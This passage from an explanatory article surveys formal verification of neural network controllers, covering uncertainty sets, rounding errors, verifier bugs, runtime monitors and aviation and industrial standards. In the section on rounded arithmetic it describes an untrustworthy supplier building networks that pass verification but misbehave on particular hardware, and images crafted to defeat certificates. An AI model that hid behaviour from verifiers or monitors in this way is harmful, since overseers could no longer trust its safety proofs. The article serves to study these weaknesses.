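Control engineers therefore include model error in the proof. They replace the single plant with an uncertainty set, which contains every plant they consider possible, and prove the specification for all of them. If the rod is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long, the ratio is between about 9.1 and 11.1, and a verifier that covers this range would reject the factor of 11 and could accept 12. The proof covers only the errors that someone thought to include, so a range of rod lengths doesn't account for a rod that bends or a motor with slack in its gears.

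Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare a machine under neural control with a trusted linear reference model, and bound the difference between their outputs:

1. Split the plant into a linear part and a remainder. For a robot arm with one joint, gravity contributes −10·sin θ, which equals −10·θ + 10·δ with δ = θ − sin θ.
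2. Limit the remainder. For angles up to 90 degrees, δ lies between 0 and 0.364·θ. The proof uses only these limits, so it covers every function between them.
3. Describe the difference between the network's command and the reference controller's command in a similar way, with a linear part and a limited remainder.
4. Express the limits as integral quadratic constraints, and search for the smallest bound on the output difference that they imply.

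For the arm, the total size of the angle error over a run is at most 4% of the combined size of the target signal and the reference angle. The remainder in this example is a known function, so the set accounts for the error from treating the arm as linear but not for errors in the mass or friction coefficient, though the same kind of constraint could describe those too.

Zenati and Aouf draw this bound as a band around the reference angle at every moment, but it doesn't limit the error at each moment. The size adds up squared errors over time, so an error of 0.5 radians that lasts a hundredth of a second has a size of only 0.05. Their theory also provides a bound on the largest momentary error, but their examples report only the bound on size. The slopes they list for the trained network are also hard to reconcile with the result. Taken at face value, they mean the network pushes the arm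 away from its resting position with a strength of 11.2 per radian, while gravity pulls it back with only 10, so the arm would not settle there. The slopes may refer to rescaled inputs.

Their second example is a capsule that descends through the Martian atmosphere, steered by a network with three hidden layers of 40 units. The bounds on its deviation from the reference are between 10% and 20% for the position coordinates and between 1% and 2.5% for the velocities. They also plot two simulated descents. Both stay within the bounds, but one is captioned as a failed landing. Such bounds are useful only if every descent within them also meets the real requirement.

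Both examples are simulations, and few controllers with proofs have been tested on hardware. In *Neural Lander* (2019), Guanya Shi and colleagues flew a drone using a neural network that predicted how air near the ground would push on the drone. They limited the network's Lipschitz constant and proved the controller stable, assuming the prediction error stays below a fixed limit. The drone landed more accurately than it did with a standard controller. Test flights can reveal errors above that limit, but even many successful flights can't prove that the error will always stay below it.

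### Disturbances and timing

The assumed limit on wind or sensor noise comes from measurements, but most disturbances have no hard maximum. If the limit covers 99.99% of time steps, a controller that acts 100 times a second will meet a larger disturbance every 100 seconds on average. A higher limit makes this rarer but shrinks the region that can be certified, until no region can be certified at all. For the earlier controller with a limited command, this happened when gusts could exceed about 0.4. In practice, engineers pick a limit that disturbances rarely exceed, so the guarantee for the real machine is probabilistic.

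Timing can matter just as much. For the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k), the controller u(k) = −1.1·x(k) brings the state to zero in one step. If the computer needs a whole step to calculate the command, the controller applies −1.1·x(k−1) instead, and the state oscillates with swings that grow by about 5% per step. The weaker controller u(k) = −0.3·x(k−1) stabilizes the plant despite the delay. A proof can account for a known delay if the state includes past measurements, but each step of delay then adds one dimension per measurement.

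Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that their analysis treats the controller as continuous and leaves out sampling, quantization and computing delays. Computing delays are easier to bound for a layered network than for a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, because the network performs the same operations for every input.

### Rounded arithmetic

Most neural network verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic. This keeps only about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer can't store 16,777,217 in this format, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that different processors add in different orders, and that some parallel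 processors change the order from one run to the next.

Rounding can also make an increasing function decrease in places. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in their hidden units, always increases with x in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in its 32-bit version, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

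Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to contradict certificates. They looked for images that a complete verifier had certified with almost no margin, then found altered images inside the certified balls that the running network mislabelled. Szász and colleagues consider an untrustworthy supplier, who can build a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware. None of the verifiers they tested gave correct bounds for such networks once deployed. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic wouldn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

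The danger is smaller for a controller that engineers train themselves and whose command varies continuously. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a 32-bit sum of n terms, added in any order, at roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 64 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, that is less than 0.00004. Later layers can amplify the error, but an engineer can bound this too and include the total in the proof as a small disturbance to the command. For the sum with 16,777,216, the same formula allows an error of about 6, so a verifier that used it would answer "unknown" instead of giving a false proof. A network that chooses between separate advisories is less protected, because a tiny error can change the choice when two scores are almost equal.

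Controllers with few inputs can also avoid the problem entirely. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs, a method that Bak and Tran later built on. If engineers run the network on every rounded input, using the same system that will control the machine, the outputs already include all the arithmetic errors, so engineers don't have to model them. Two 12-bit sensors have about 17 million combinations of readings, which is easy to check for a small network. Five such sensors have about 10¹⁸, so the rounding would have to be much coarser. The method also assumes that the computer always gives the same output for the same input.

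### Bugs in the verifier

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested verifiers on small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden from standard attacks as in the competition's soundness benchmark. The totals of false proofs below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 |
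| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

PyRAT and the newer Marabou didn't support the networks that contain 20 of the counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library that computes bounds. The library assumed that the windows of an averaging layer always lie exactly side by side, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

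None of the tools gave a false proof for the fully connected networks with ten inputs, which most resemble typical controllers. That is mildly reassuring, although those networks contain only 31 of the planted counterexamples.

Competitions can miss such bugs because, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, the true answer to a competition problem is generally unknown. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points. In 2023, for example, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark where no participant found a counterexample, and this result later turned out to be unsound.

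If tools had to output checkable proofs, as the competition's organisers hope, only the checker would need to be correct. Another idea is to verify the finished program instead of the network, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools account for rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

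### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from machines to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In control, the world model is the plant and its uncertainty set.

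In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs concern the model rather than the physical world. He argues that the world is too complex, and our measurements of it too incomplete, for strong guarantees about how AI systems will affect it.

In low-dimensional control, a proof can be useful even though every model is wrong, which answers the simplest version of this objection. A proof over an uncertainty set can still hold when the model has errors, and each limit in the set is a measurable physical quantity. An imperfect model can also help find real faults, as when Bak and Tran found collisions under ideal conditions.

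But control also shows how much work it takes to build a world model. Physicists have understood the pendulum for centuries, yet a proof about a particular one still depends on measured limits for its length, the wind and the computer's delay. If the controller uses a camera, the model also needs an image generator, and nobody can formally prove that its images match what a real camera would capture. A general-purpose AI system acts mainly through people, and there is no accepted list of state variables for people, let alone equations. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that adequate world models exist today, and they hope that AI will help to build them. The successes in control give little reason to expect adequate models for systems whose effects can't be described with a few measurable quantities.

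### Monitors and backup controllers

An engineer who can't prove that a learned controller is safe can put a simpler, proven system around it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes one such arrangement, called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple backup controller stands by. A runtime monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and switches to the backup before it no longer could.

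For the car approaching a wall, the monitor can use the earlier barrier function, B = p − v²/8, where p is the distance and v the speed. The network drives while B is above zero, and the backup brakes fully before B falls below zero. This needs only the earlier proof that full braking keeps B from falling. That proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even if the network has a billion weights or an engineer retrains it every week.

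A barrier-function filter steps in more gradually. At every moment, it chooses the command closest to the network's own command that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α·B

where α is a positive constant. When B is large, it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it may hardly fall at all. For the car, this becomes a minimum deceleration of 4·(1 − α·B/v). The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second if α is 1 per second and the network doesn't brake at all.

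| Distance to wall | B | Simplex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 | no intervention | no intervention |
| 60 m | 10 | no intervention | brake at 2 m/s² |
| 55 m | 5 | no intervention | brake at 3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | brake at 4 m/s² | brake at 4 m/s² |

For many machines, the command affects the rate of change of B linearly, so finding the closest permitted command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. A digital monitor also has to allow for the distance the car travels between checks, which is ten metres at two checks per second.

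A monitor is easier to prove safe than the network if a simple safe action exists and the monitor can measure the state it needs. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. With many state variables, finding a barrier function can be as hard as certifying the network. If the monitor relies on a camera, the proof must also account for perception error.

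Worst-case assumptions account for most of the lost performance. The assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared allows for the worst slope. On a level road, the same brakes achieve 5, so the car could stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres, but the backup takes over at 50. A safe system can also be useless if the network keeps steering towards the edge of the safe region, because the backup may then stop the car so often that it never arrives.

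The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement for human pilots since 2014. When an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts a crash into the ground, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It doesn't need a model of the pilot. The system waits until the last moment because pilots would be tempted to switch it off if it interrupted ordinary low flying.

In tests of AI-controlled F-16s, a pilot in the cockpit takes the monitor's place and can switch between human and AI control (Taylor, 2026, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). The added equipment connects to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software. This setup allows experiments with an unproven controller, but no theorem guarantees that the pilot will notice a problem in time.

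### Aviation rules

Aviation regulators require developers to connect each software function to a documented requirement and show through testing that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Developers must also examine equipment failures and invalid inputs. This is difficult for a network, because its behaviour comes from training data instead of rules a programmer wrote.

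A formal proof seems well suited to this system, since it connects a network's behaviour directly to a written requirement. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for ordinary aviation software, already lets developers replace some tests with proofs. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool whose bugs could let a fault go unnoticed. It may be hard to qualify neural network verifiers this way, given the false proofs reported in *SoundnessBench*.

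The new documents on machine learning give formal proof a smaller role:

- EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It asks for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. Formal methods are one possible way to provide part of this evidence, but the paper doesn't require them.
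- EASA and Collins Aerospace studied such methods in more depth in the ForMuLA report of 2023. Their example is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so it advises maintenance staff and doesn't control an aircraft. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes a benchmark from Collins for the same kind of task.
- SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. It sets out a development process, in which a proof could serve as evidence, rather than a method of proof.
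- The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It recommends starting with low-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. It makes no formal proof mandatory.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that both regulators are still developing their guidance. The topics it lists include model validation, data quality, transparency and monitoring in service, but not formal proof. It also notes that retraining a network creates new certification questions. A proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones, but an engineer can rerun the verifier, which may take only minutes for a small controller.

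Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as possible measures, but it doesn't require a formal proof. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft covered by EU aviation law. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

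### Industrial plants and systems in service

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural controllers for its accelerators and industrial equipment. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) review methods for checking such controllers in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*. They note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, doesn't address the use of neural networks in safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. A plant that follows this standard can still use a network for ordinary control, with a conventional safety system as a backup, much as in Simplex.

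The role of formal proof is clearer in newer documents. Fink and colleagues name three that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. In the workflow they describe, a safety engineer identifies a hazard, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature, and a formal methods expert translates the limit into something a verifier can read. Because the three use different technical languages, they often misunderstand each other and have to repeat the process several times.

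Their most concrete case is a network that imitates an optimisation-based controller for a cooling tower at the Large Hadron Collider. In an earlier project, engineers at CERN checked properties such as whether the network could ever choose a fan speed within a given range. They gave the verifier the opposite claim, that no input leads to such a speed, so a counterexample would show that one does. Because such properties concern only the network, checking them doesn't show whether the water temperature stays within its limits over time.

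Fink and colleagues also considered checking the code that runs on the final controller, which can reveal bugs introduced when engineers translate the network into code. In their experience, the available tools can't handle large or deep networks. The team plans further case studies and first attempts to apply the new standards at CERN.

There appears to be no public record of anyone formally verifying the closed loop of a neural controller in routine safety-critical service. ACAS Xu, the field's best-known example, doesn't count because its standard, published in 2020, uses lookup tables instead of the neural networks that researchers verify. Companies and armed forces may have verified controllers that they haven't disclosed.
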